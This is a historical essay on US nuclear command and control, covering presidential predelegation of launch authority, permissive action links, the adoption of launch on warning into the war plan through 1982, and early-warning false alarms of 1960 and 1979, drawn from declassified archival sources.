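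Some accounts say the work on the locks in Europe was finished by September 1962, but The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a March 1963 paper assigning the NATO locks "highest national priority", which suggests the work was still under way. The library also lists an August 1963 paper on locks for Minuteman, the new land-based missile.

Other forces waited much longer for the locks. Kennedy's 1962 order covered only weapons in the NATO commands, so it left out the Strategic Air Command's bombers in the United States. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that various tactical weapons, meant for shorter-range battlefield use, still had no permissive action links, and installing them took another two years. The Navy got them last, in 1996 or 1997. The military had resisted the locks partly because it feared that a malfunction would disable weapons in a crisis, the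 "always" half of the always/never dilemma.

The Minuteman locks may have done little for years after the Air Force installed them. Blair, the former missile officer, said that the Strategic Air Command worried that crews would not have the codes when they needed them, so it set every code to eight zeros. He said that until 1977 crews had to confirm the zeros as part of the launch checklist. The Air Force later told the House Armed Services Committee that such a code had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman. If "enable" means unlocking a missile to fire it, both statements could be true, since nobody has fired one in war. If Blair was right, the Air Force obeyed the order to install locks but kept its missiles as ready to launch as they would have been without them.

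A working lock restrains only people who don't have the code. Where a commander's headquarters held the codes, the locks gave him firmer control over his units but did not limit his own advance authority. The Strategic Air Command, whose chief, General Thomas Power, could order retaliation against the Soviet Union, had few locks of any kind in 1962. General Horace Wade, who served under Power, said he used to worry about how much Power controlled in those years. Wade recalled that the command's power "was in his hands, and he knew it".

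### The 1964 campaign

Johnson first dealt with the instructions at a meeting with the Joint Chiefs on the evening of 4 March 1964. The Chiefs had updated and simplified the text, now code-named Furtherance. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, published Clifton's handwritten notes of the briefing. If commanders could not reach the president, they were to go to the vice president, and if there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands". The vice presidency was vacant that year because Johnson had left it to become president. As Burr reads the notes, the officials assumed that authority passed from the president to McNamara, the defense secretary, but by law the Speaker of the House was next in line.

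At the same meeting Johnson agreed to release nuclear air-defense weapons to Canadian forces in a surprise attack or a declared state of war. McNamara recommended the updated instructions on 14 March, fourteen months after he had called predelegation contrary to American interests. Government censors removed the one observation in his memorandum, so it is unclear whether he repeated his doubts. On 26 March Johnson approved the text, which he understood to be "basically the same" as what Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued. He also asked Bundy to check with McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk that it reflected "our coordinated views".

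Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president that year, proposed letting the NATO commander decide on the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Democrats called this reckless. But the NATO commander was an American general who also headed European Command, and the instructions Johnson had just signed already allowed him to use nuclear weapons against a major assault on his forces if he could not get a decision in time. Goldwater's proposal was close to the existing secret policy, but without Eisenhower's conditions.

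Johnson answered him in a speech in Seattle on 16 September, saying that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Six days later Bundy told Johnson privately that this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". The National Security Archive thinks the likely accuser Bundy had in mind was Eisenhower, who certainly knew the facts. Bundy gave Johnson a choice between standing by the speech and issuing a statement that acknowledged "very specialized contingencies for which certain Presidential instructions already exist". Bundy preferred the statement.

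In the *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* of 23 September, Bundy (1964) summarized the four emergencies that the instructions covered. He pointed out to Johnson that Eisenhower's rules were more lenient for weapons used only in the upper air or at sea, and suggested that the White House might take account of the distinction "in anything we say in the next few days". He seems to have been looking for a true statement that would alarm nobody. The White House could have used the distinction to say that the president had delegated the defense of American skies and coasts and kept tight control of everything else, but this would have glossed over the authority to answer a conventional assault in Europe.

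Johnson did not correct the record, so voters in November chose between a candidate who had proposed delegation and a president who claimed sole control while several commanders held his written permission. Bundy, who knew the terms of the delegation, did not think the Seattle speech could be adequately defended by arguing that a president who sets those terms is still exercising control.

### Furtherance

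The instructions next came up for decision on 14 October 1968, during meetings about halting the bombing of North Vietnam. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, had sent Johnson a memorandum on them in September. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), a single page marked for the president's eyes only, shows how briefly the group discussed them. Clifford explained that the instructions applied if the president "has been killed or cannot be found" and were meant to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command.

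He then recommended three changes. First, commanders could respond to an attack on the United States by striking only one country, and could limit the response, because the attack might be small or accidental. The old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Second, the response to a conventional attack would be conventional instead of nuclear. Third, commanders would receive two documents instead of one. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the revision essential and said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that all the Chiefs and commanders had been consulted, and the other service chiefs present concurred. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

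If a single Soviet missile had accidentally exploded over an American city in the summer of 1968 and killed the visiting president, the head of the Strategic Air Command would have confirmed a nuclear explosion and been unable to reach the president. If Clifford described them correctly, the orders directed him to attack the Soviet Union with everything the plan provided, and also China, which had fired nothing. McNamara had feared this kind of mistake in 1963, and the response he feared stayed in the instructions for more than five years afterward.

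Clifford's account doesn't quite fit Bundy's summary of 1964. Bundy described the authorized retaliation as a strategic attack on the Soviet Union, without mentioning China, and treated it as permitted, whereas Clifford spoke of a response that the orders required. Bundy may have simplified, or the text may have changed in the meantime, since officials exchanged papers about Furtherance from 1965 to 1967. Burr offers a third possibility, that the war plan of the period let a president hold back strikes on particular countries, but the instructions apparently did not tell a commander acting alone to spare China. The 1964 text would probably settle the question, but the government has released it only in heavily censored form.

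Burr also reads the old instructions as requiring a full nuclear counterattack even after a conventional attack, but the notes support only a weaker claim. Clifford discussed conventional attack separately and said only that the planned response was nuclear. He could have meant the local use of nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, which Eisenhower had allowed. Burr himself asks which plan Clifford meant.

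The change on conventional attack still went furthest. It removed the danger Bundy had warned Kennedy about in 1961, that a general who could not reach Washington would start a nuclear war over a conventional battle. Burr calls it a step toward a policy of no first use. NATO had moved away from automatic nuclear response in 1967. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate heavily against any American strike, so a commander who responded in full would have risked the destruction of whatever had survived the first attack. Both developments came before October 1968, and Burr can't explain why the revision had not happened under McNamara, who had argued for flexibility for years.

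The Pentagon briefed the commanders on 4 November. An additional document summarized American nuclear agreements with foreign countries as of 8 October, so that a commander could check which ones applied before firing from another country's territory. Dulles had raised that problem ten years earlier. The orders also specified how "personal authority" would pass to others if a commander was unavailable.

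This provision applied to the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European and Pacific commands, and the continental air defenses. By November 1968, then, the head of the Pacific command held Furtherance authority, and the Pentagon had an official written procedure for it to pass from him to subordinates. This is relevant to Ellsberg's testimony about the Pacific, but it does not prove his claim about majors in 1960.

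### The evidence since 1968

Few documents are available from after this point. Johnson's staff apparently passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and historians found them in Kissinger's files. The available papers don't show whether Nixon kept or changed the policy, and no later president's instructions are public.

Testimony about later years comes mostly from people who could not or would not say much. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, told a House subcommittee in 1976 that the air-defense command had received delegated authority under severe restrictions. He expressed "serious doubt" about the broader allegation that Eisenhower had delegated his authority to other commanders. Documents later proved that allegation true, which is a reason for caution about denials from well-placed officers. Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense,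 told *The New Yorker* in 1985, "There are contingency plans. I just really can't discuss them."

Blair's studies indicated that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. When the first Eisenhower documents came out in March 1998, he said the precedent had continued "probably to the present time", but acknowledged that his research extended only through the Reagan administration, according to the Acronym Institute (1998), a disarmament research group. His claim about the 1990s was therefore an inference from earlier practice. The same week, a senior White House official declined to comment, while unnamed sources said that some elements of predelegation still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

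In *Loose Cannons* (2020), Blair wrote that around 1993 President Bill Clinton and William Perry, who served as his defense secretary, "quietly rolled back" predelegation but left the distributed codes in military custody. This conflicts with what Blair believed in 1998, so he had probably learned something in between. The later account is compatible with the unnamed sources if the rollback was partial, but no released document confirms it. If the codes stayed in military custody, a later president could restore the authority by signing an order, and a commander might be physically able to act without that authority.

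Official papers since then give only hints. Burr (2001) reported that a Defense Department representative apparently opposed releasing all of Eisenhower's instructions because some of the text related to war plans then in effect. That may mean that parts of the old wording had survived for forty years, though the wording could have stayed in the plans after the delegation ended. In 2016 the State Department's International Security Advisory Board wrote that "there is no pre-delegation of release authority", but added that arrangements for when leaders cannot be reached "might be an exception". Eisenhower's provision on retaliation was such an arrangement. The Pentagon's statement in 2024 that the president is the sole authority does not settle the matter, because Johnson made much the same claim in Seattle.

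Presidents have also prepared for decapitation through continuity-of-government plans, which expanded under Carter and Reagan and are meant to keep a lawful successor alive and able to give orders. Unlike delegation to an officer, these plans keep the decision with the president, because the successor holds that office. But the successor may be unprepared. Brent Scowcroft, Gerald Ford's former national security adviser, observed in 1981 that apart from the secretaries of state and defense, the potential successors were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command. Nobody outside the government knows whether these plans have replaced predelegation or operate alongside it.

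Secrecy about the old instructions continued for decades after the Cold War. The National Security Archive waited nine years for an uncensored copy of the one-page record of the 1968 meeting, and the National Archives turned down its first appeal. On 18 October 1968, the Joint Chiefs sent a related cable about executing the war plan. Its opening paragraph concerned the president's control over carrying out the plan. Reviewers released that paragraph in the 1990s, but later reviewers blacked it out.

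## How launch on warning entered the US war plan, 1958 to 1982

Predelegation dealt with a president who could not give an order because he was dead or out of reach. By 1958 officials had begun to think about a president who was reachable but had only minutes to decide. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wanted an agreed procedure for launching nuclear retaliation, and in May the State Department official Robert Fearey outlined the possible cases. In one, electronic sensors had detected an incoming Soviet attack, and Fearey thought "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch. Burr (2001) points out in *Launch on Warning* that even civilian officials already assumed that launching before the attack landed would be possible and necessary.

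### Missiles that nobody can recall

Reacting quickly to a warning was fairly safe with bombers because they could be recalled. In 1958 Eisenhower approved a system called positive control, which let the Strategic Air Command launch its bombers on a warning. The crews would fly to points in the Arctic near Soviet territory and circle there until ordered to attack or return, so a false alarm need not start a war. Intercontinental missiles, by contrast, could not be recalled after launch. Wainstein and colleagues describe the years from 1954 to 1960 as a drive to react faster without losing reliability, and the arrival of the missile in 1957 upset much of the thinking behind that drive.

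On 3 June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, told Eisenhower that infrared sensors might detect Soviet missiles as they took off, giving the United States time to fire its own before the attack destroyed them. He was describing launch on warning, though he did not endorse the satellite program that was supposed to provide the sensors. The president's science advisers doubted the program would work and preferred to mount the sensors on high-altitude U-2 aircraft.

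A year later the National Security Council's Planning Board, which prepared papers for the council, found it "questionable" that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the strength of a warning system alone. Critics have repeated this objection ever since. The United States was building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of large northern radars that would give about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack. The board thought this was hardly enough time to assess the warning, decide and send an order, and it doubted that the radars would deserve enough confidence to justify a launch. It wanted a network of bomb alarms to report actual explosions on American soil. Burr thinks Gerard Smith, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, probably contributed to the paper. A few weeks earlier Smith had questioned the NATO commander's demand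 for missiles that could react within five minutes of a warning.

McNamara's position is harder to determine. In November 1961 he assured Senator John Stennis that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order, and launch all the alert bombers, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas D missiles. Burr doubts that the Atlas, a cumbersome liquid-fueled missile, could have left the ground in time. In 1962 General Bernard Schriever argued that infrared satellites would make launch on warning possible, and McNamara was reportedly furious. He told Schriever that the country would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The story comes from an interview with one witness, Jack Ruina, but it fits McNamara's refusal that August to deploy the satellites. He thought they cost too much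 and duplicated other systems, and that stronger silos had made early warning less important. He had told Stennis what the forces could do, not what he would allow, so his two statements may also be compatible.

The figure of 10,000 missiles made strategic sense. A country that expects to lose most of its missiles can buy enough for some to survive, and then has no reason to rush a launch. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen, 200 fewer than the Air Force wanted.

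The United States acquired the Minuteman missile in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. The Minuteman burned solid fuel, so crews could fire it in seconds, while earlier missiles took up to 15 minutes. On 26 October, Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told Kennedy that once the first 20 were on normal alert, crews could launch all of them "in thirty seconds". Wainstein and colleagues count the value of "preserving time for deliberation" before taking irrevocable action among the lessons of the crisis.

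### The best military answer

Preemption, the other way to use the missiles before an attack could destroy them, was becoming less attractive. In September 1963 Kennedy heard an estimate that even after an American first strike, Soviet retaliation would cause 30 million American casualties, and he said preemption was "not possible for us". For planners who also refused to absorb an attack before retaliating, launch on warning was the only option left.

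In 1968 Strategic Air Command planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads high above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles trapped in their silos until more accurate warheads arrived from the Soviet Union. The planners concluded that "fire on warning" was the best military answer but was "politically unacceptable". The National Security Archive (2019) suggests it was unacceptable because it would reduce presidential control. The planners expected the objections to fade as sensors improved and the national leadership adopted faster procedures. They also noted that crews would need new safety rules and shorter checklists.

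In 1969 the White House also had a political reason to oppose launch on warning. President Nixon was asking Congress for a system to shoot down incoming missiles, and opponents such as Senator Albert Gore Sr. suggested launch on warning as a cheaper way to protect the silos. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, wrote a paper to help Henry Kissinger persuade newspaper columnists that the suggestion was "dangerous and irresponsible". Lynn did have real evidence about false alarms.

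Gerard Smith objected again in 1970, by then the head of the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union. When the chief Soviet negotiator mentioned that governments might launch their silo-based missiles on warning, Smith replied that trusting "possibly fallible" signals in this way would be very dangerous. He acknowledged that Soviet uncertainty about American plans might help deter an attack and even give him bargaining leverage. But he thought a mistaken Soviet view of American policy was riskier, so he quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's hope that no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy.

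Paul Nitze, a hawkish former deputy defense secretary on the same delegation, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis and always contrary to American strategic policy. But he feared that the Soviets would put several separately aimed warheads on their heavy SS-9 missile, and he saw only three responses: building a first-strike force, moving all American missiles to submarines, or adopting launch on warning. He conceded that the United States might "be forced" into the last.

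### Why the silos seemed doomed

Nitze's fear depended on how accurate Soviet warheads would become, which nobody knew. In March 1971 the Defense Department expected the threat to Minuteman by the mid-1970s, while the intelligence agencies expected it later in the decade at the earliest. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a RAND Corporation report for the Air Force, cited estimates that Soviet warheads would typically miss by 1,500 to 6,000 feet, with some projections as low as 600. At the low end, other characteristics of the silos and warheads made little difference.

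Missiles that survived an attack would also have needed power to stay usable. Builder and colleagues analyzed an attack by 1,000 Soviet warheads that typically missed by 3,500 feet. About 840 silos would survive, but most of the diesel generators would not, so only about 125 missiles would still work after the first day and fewer than 60 after a month. A president who rode out the attack might therefore still have had to use most of the surviving missiles within hours.

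The arms agreements of 1972 barred the United States from building new silos or defending the old ones with interceptors. Moving the missiles elsewhere or scrapping them would have been expensive or unpopular. Launch on warning looked cheap by comparison, and it would work no matter how accurate Soviet missiles became.

### What the sensors could see

The most detailed account of the sensors and the timing is in *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), which the aircraft and missile company McDonnell Douglas wrote for the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The table gives the study's description of the four warning systems.

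| Sensors | What they detected | When the alert arrived after a Soviet launch | Main weakness in 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England | Land-based missiles in mid-flight | 12 to 15 minutes | Half the flight was already over |
| Over-the-horizon radio receivers from Britain to the Mediterranean | Land-based missiles passing through the upper atmosphere | Up to about 7 minutes | Confirming a launch took about 5 minutes of data processing |
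| Converted air-defense radars in the United States | Missiles from nearby submarines | About 3 minutes | The newest Soviet submarine missile could fly over most of them |
| Infrared satellites | The heat of rockets leaving land or sea | 1.5 to 2 minutes | Not fully in service until about 1973 |

The satellites, which the Air Force renamed the Defense Support Program, grew out of the program that McNamara had refused to deploy. They increased the warning of a land-based attack from about 15 minutes to nearly 30. Until they were ready, a submarine attack might have hit Washington without warning.

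The false-alarm rates were in dispute. Lynn reported in 1969 that half of the initial reports from the over-the-horizon system were false, and that the new satellites might produce one false alarm a year. The company listed about one false alarm every six months for the same over-the-horizon system, and at most one in seven years for the northern radars. Part of the gap is probably because Lynn counted initial reports, while the company seems to have counted alarms that remained after processing.

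The company called the chance of two different kinds of sensor giving matching false alarms at the same moment "infinitesimal". It also argued that nobody could mistake a real surprise attack for an accident, because the attacker would need 13 two-megaton warheads just to cover the Minuteman escape routes for an instant, and would also have to hit more than 50 bomber bases and command centers at the outset. These are good arguments about sensors and stray missiles, but they don't cover the computers and people that combine the sensor reports, and the false alarm of November 1979 came from a computer.

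### Counting the minutes

The thirty seconds in Zuckert's letter covered only the time a missile needed and left out the time its crews and commanders needed. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed four minutes to write, encode and send a launch order from the Pentagon to the missile fields, and 11 more for the crews to receive, decode, authenticate and execute it. A rising Minuteman remained vulnerable to nuclear explosions for almost another three minutes. The total time from the president's decision to the missiles' escape was 18 minutes.

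The 11-minute interval surprised the analysts. Air Force doctrine set it to suit the slowest crew, because any of a squadron's five launch centers could cancel a launch by another, and a crew that had not finished its procedures had to cancel it. The missiles also needed a common starting time so that their warheads would not destroy one another over the target. The interval had once been six minutes, but some crews could not finish in that time.

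Blair, who began crew service in 1972, told the National Security Archive that crews needed three minutes at most. He thought 11 minutes might have been the standard in the late 1960s. Three minutes seems the better figure for the years when the satellites were working, partly because the company admitted that it lacked detailed information about the Minuteman command system. The next table applies both figures to a land-based missile attack that takes 30 minutes to arrive.

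| Minutes | Radars only, 11-minute crews | Satellites, 11-minute crews | Radars only, 3-minute crews | Satellites, 3-minute crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet flight time | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Before the warning arrives | 15 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| To encode and send the order | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| For the crews | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| For the missiles to fly clear | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Left for assessing, conferring and deciding | −3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

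With radars alone and the slower crews, the missiles would have been three minutes too late even if the president had decided instantly. If the company's figures are right, the 15 minutes that McNamara thought sufficient in 1961 was not enough even for the much faster Minuteman. The satellites made launch on warning possible at either crew speed, and the faster crews added eight minutes. The time in the last row also has to cover the assessment and the briefing, so the president would have had less than that to decide. The company warned that in a complete surprise, just assembling the leadership could take hours.

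Submarine missiles change the result because they could reach the Missouri missile base in about 10 minutes and the northernmost bases in about 14, or somewhat sooner on a flattened path. With satellites and the 11-minute crews, the Minutemen would have been clear about 19 minutes after the Soviet launch, even if the president decided instantly. With Blair's figure, an instant decision would have had them clear after about 11 minutes. The president would then have had up to three minutes to save the northernmost missiles, but it would have been too late to save the Missouri ones.

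Soviet submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy silos, however, so they could only pin the Minutemen down. The company calculated that pinning them down for 20 minutes would take about 600 missiles on station, which would require a fleet of 56 submarines. The Soviets had 12 of that type in service. Against a smaller attack, Minuteman crews could launch at random, a few seconds apart, so that each Soviet warhead would probably catch no more than three missiles. The company's analysts did not expect anyone to want to use this tactic, but they thought it was enough that the Soviets could not rule it out.

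Builder and colleagues at RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles could reach a safe altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. The company's comparable figure was 18 minutes, or 10 with Blair's crew time. RAND's estimate is lower because it assumes that the Air Force would modify its launch procedures. RAND concluded that seven minutes was fast enough to escape land-based missiles but not submarine-launched ones.

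A 1981 Pentagon report found that the first attacks on American command and communications systems would come 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. Officials would have had to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order within that time. The report concluded that "no combination of systems and procedure" was fast enough, even with American forces already on high alert.

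The RAND and Pentagon figures measure different intervals, so they do not contradict each other. RAND measured from the president's decision until the missiles were safe. The Pentagon's interval ended when communications failed, before a crew had turned a key. An attack aimed at silos would have given the president perhaps 10 or 20 minutes, but one aimed first at Washington and the communications lines would have given him almost no time, so launch on warning did not solve the decapitation problem.

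Faster crews could launch before any Soviet missile exploded, which removed an accidental safeguard against false alarms. The company mentioned this safeguard only as a reassurance, pointing out that under the slow procedure, Soviet submarine missiles would have exploded on American soil before any Minuteman could leave, confirming the warning. The confirming explosion, however, might well have killed the president.

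### A capability without a policy

Officials who disliked launch on warning still saw value in having the capability. In January 1971 Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, wrote that the Soviets would be able to detect such a capability and that this could deter them from striking first. He added that he was not advocating the tactic's adoption. If the president did launch, Perez suggested firing only 200 to 300 missiles at military targets away from cities.

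Harold Brown made the same case to Kissinger that May. Brown, a former Air Force secretary who was then president of the California Institute of Technology, wanted the United States to be able to launch on "unambiguous" warning, but not necessarily to adopt this as doctrine. He conceded that false warnings meant it was not a "sure tactic", but thought it would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive" for Moscow. K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff replied that in a crisis the capability might push one side or the other into acting too quickly.

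This argument requires only that a Soviet planner think the silos might be empty, whatever an American president would actually do. A public commitment to launch on warning would have caused an uproar at home, and a public promise never to do so would have lost the deterrent benefit, so the best position was to say as little as possible. In 1972 Nixon left the option open by rejecting only "sole reliance" on launch on warning, which he said would force the country to "live at the edge of a precipice". Builder and colleagues explicitly recommended that the Air Force develop the technical capability for its deterrent value without declaring a policy, which opponents would attack as dangerous and unstable. They also thought the survival of the missiles was not important enough to justify such an awesome commitment.

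On 22 December 1975 President Ford's National Security Council discussed a possible Soviet attack on US missile silos. Kissinger said the United States could launch on warning and cause 80 million Soviet casualties with Minutemen alone. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected that this was "accident prone" and dangerous. Kissinger replied that command arrangements could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. This did not address Iklé's worry that a president might act on a false warning. Burr notes that it also would not have ruled out launches under predelegation. Kissinger and the Pentagon officials cared more about keeping Moscow uncertain, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational".

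The Air Force wanted to go further and launch an unarmed Minuteman from California in response to a real satellite signal, to make American claims more credible. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Ellsworth cancelled the demonstration, perhaps because it was too controversial.

Missile crews trained for launch on warning despite this ambiguity. Blair recalled practicing it about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and that the whole force and its command system were geared to that timing. The Archive could not establish when planners first believed the capability was ready. But a threat meant to impress Soviet planners requires crews who can carry it out, and those crews would do the same thing whether or not their superiors intended to follow through.

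### Into the war plan

The Carter administration reviewed launch on warning in 1978, while studying how to modernize the land-based missiles. Pentagon analysts apparently found that the capability already existed and agreed that it might enhance deterrence, but they objected to depending on it. The president and his possible successors would have to know the assessment systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. If communications with the president failed, somebody would have to transfer authority quickly to "a properly briefed and survivable figure", which comes close to predelegation. The analysts acknowledged that the president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

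Even if the warning is perfectly accurate, the president has to choose a response to the largest attack in history before he can learn its effects or consult more than a few people. Better sensors would not remove this problem, so it is a stronger objection to launch on warning than the fear of false alarms.

The administration's broader review of nuclear targeting, led by the Defense Department official Leon Sloss, repeated these concerns but still recommended a limited version of launch on warning. It proposed a special option using only land-based missiles against a "broad set" of military and command targets, while trying to spare the population. Brown, now secretary of defense, accepted this as an "interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" but not as a substitute for protecting the missiles. He wanted the option ready in 1981 or 1982, but kept out of the war plan until it fitted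 with the rest of the plan.

Launch on warning entered the plan on 1 October 1979, in the version called SIOP-5D. The released documents don't show why it arrived so early. Brown may have changed his mind, or the planners may have acted without waiting for him. In his later documentary history, Burr describes how the staff who wrote the plan in Nebraska worked without close civilian scrutiny until the mid-1980s, so their plans could depart from presidential guidance.

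Around this time the Joint Chiefs of Staff added "launch under attack" to their dictionary of military terms. They defined it as executing the war plan after a warning of nuclear attack and "prior to first impact". The definition did not require reports of explosions, the safeguard that the Planning Board had wanted in 1960. Blair connected predelegation to a narrower sense of the term, a launch after confirmation. Senior commanders with advance authority had to wait for that confirmation before launching, and the Strategic Air Command called this "launch under attack".

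### Odom's objections and the larger attack

That fall Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, who worked for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, called the new option unwise. His first objection was that the sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. A few weeks later a computer wrongly showed a Soviet attack, and data from other warning systems showed the alarm was false, so the incident was evidence both for Odom's view and for the view that the system could be trusted.

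He also criticized the choice of targets. The plan aimed the missiles at some conventional military targets and at Soviet silos, which would be empty because their missiles would already be in flight. The strike would therefore do little to protect Americans and could provoke a major Soviet response. Sloss's review had proposed something quite different, and RAND had warned in 1975 that silos were probably poor targets. The Soviets might have kept some missiles in reserve, but the United States would have needed to know which silos held them.

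Odom's remaining objection was fratricide, the destruction of warheads by earlier explosions from their own side. If the president launched the silo missiles and then ordered one of the plan's major attacks a few minutes later, blast and radiation from the first strike would destroy large numbers of the warheads in the second. Odom asked Brzezinski to have Brown revoke the option, but the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

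Planners had treated launch under attack as a selective option, one of the smaller attacks a president could order instead of a full one. The Strategic Air Command persuaded Brown that the plan's objectives required bombers and submarines as well, and during the 1980s the option became a major attack. This reversed the reasoning in the targeting review, which was that a restrained response might keep the war from growing. Submarines at sea did not need to fire within minutes, so including them did nothing to save missiles from destruction in their silos. As a result, a president would have the least time to consider one of the largest decisions he could make.

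Under Carter's Presidential Directive 59, of July 1980, launch on warning was still not American "policy", but the armed forces were to have "pre-planned options" for vulnerable missiles. Outside the government, the physicist Richard Garwin defended launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence, in a 1979–80 article on whether it could remedy the vulnerability of Minuteman. Iklé repeated his 1975 objection in a June 1980 *Washington Post* article, "The Growing Risk of War by Accident".

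Garwin and Iklé were weighing different dangers. Garwin was concerned that a Soviet leader might calculate that he could destroy the silos. If that is the main danger, some risk of error is worth accepting to convince him that he can't. Iklé was concerned about an error during a crisis, a risk that launch on warning increases every day in order to prevent an attack that submarines already make suicidal. The 1981 finding that launch on warning was extremely unlikely to work against a well-planned attack weakened Garwin's case, since the tactic could then deter only an enemy who did not know this.

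Under Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, of October 1981, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it might respond. The military had to be ready to launch its recallable bombers on warning, which revived the Planning Board's distinction between weapons that can be recalled and weapons that cannot. The directive appears to rule out firing missiles on warning. However, the National Security Archive concludes that it left the war plan's launch-under-attack option in place, and the Joint Chiefs defined launch under attack as the same thing as launch on warning.

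By July 1982 the *New York Times* was reporting "a scary debate" over launch under attack. Readers had only hints that the option was already in the war plan. The first official confirmation came in a Strategic Air Command paper that Burr published in 2001.

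## False alarms and why the posture survived them, 1960 to 2026

Launch on warning entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979. Two days later, at four in the morning, the Pentagon's war room called William Odom, the White House aide who criticized the new option that fall. The caller said a warning system had detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes left before the missile would strike. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

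### How officers sorted the warnings

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated this and other alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained that satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also react to other heat in the atmosphere and on the ground. Officers assessed the readings in telephone conferences among four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's war room and its backup in Maryland. If they could not rule out a threat in the first conference, more senior people joined.

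| Type of conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences rose from about four a day to about twelve. They dealt with harmless events and with changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings. Of the 147 possible threats, four led to a threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, counts a fifth such conference on 6 June 1980. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, puts the alarm below that level.

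One of the four conferences was prompted by a real missile launch. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference lasted five minutes.

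Instructions published by the National Security Archive list the president's place on a threat assessment conference call as "Not Applicable". If NORAD had medium or high confidence that an attack was under way, the call immediately became a missile attack conference, which the president would join. Officers at NORAD therefore had to believe a false alarm before the president would have to decide anything.

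### The moon over Norway

The first well-known false alarm came from one of the northern radars whose reliability the National Security Council's Planning Board had doubted earlier that year. On 5 October 1960 the new radar at Thule, Greenland, signaled dozens of incoming Soviet missiles, and NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar had detected its own pulses, reflected from the moon as it rose over Norway.

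Officers soon recognized the error, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes. In the usual telling, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack on North America that day very unlikely. The American force still consisted mostly of bombers, so commanders could probably have reversed even a hasty reaction.

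### Test data on the live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The attack was a simulation NORAD had prepared to test new software. According to the U.S. Space Force's *721st msg*, the test was supposed to use an off-line backup system, but the simulated launches reached the live system.

According to Brown's account for Carter, which Odom (1979) passed to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and in the war room also received readings straight from the sensors, and within a minute they saw contradictions that a real mass attack would not have produced. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's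 display showed more than 200 on the way.

Brown wrote that the conference conclusively rejected the threat in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes for the test data and eight minutes until NORAD said it was confident that no attack was under way. If the eight minutes are right, the correction took nearly as long as the ten minutes a president might have had to assess, confer and decide, given satellite warning and slow missile crews.

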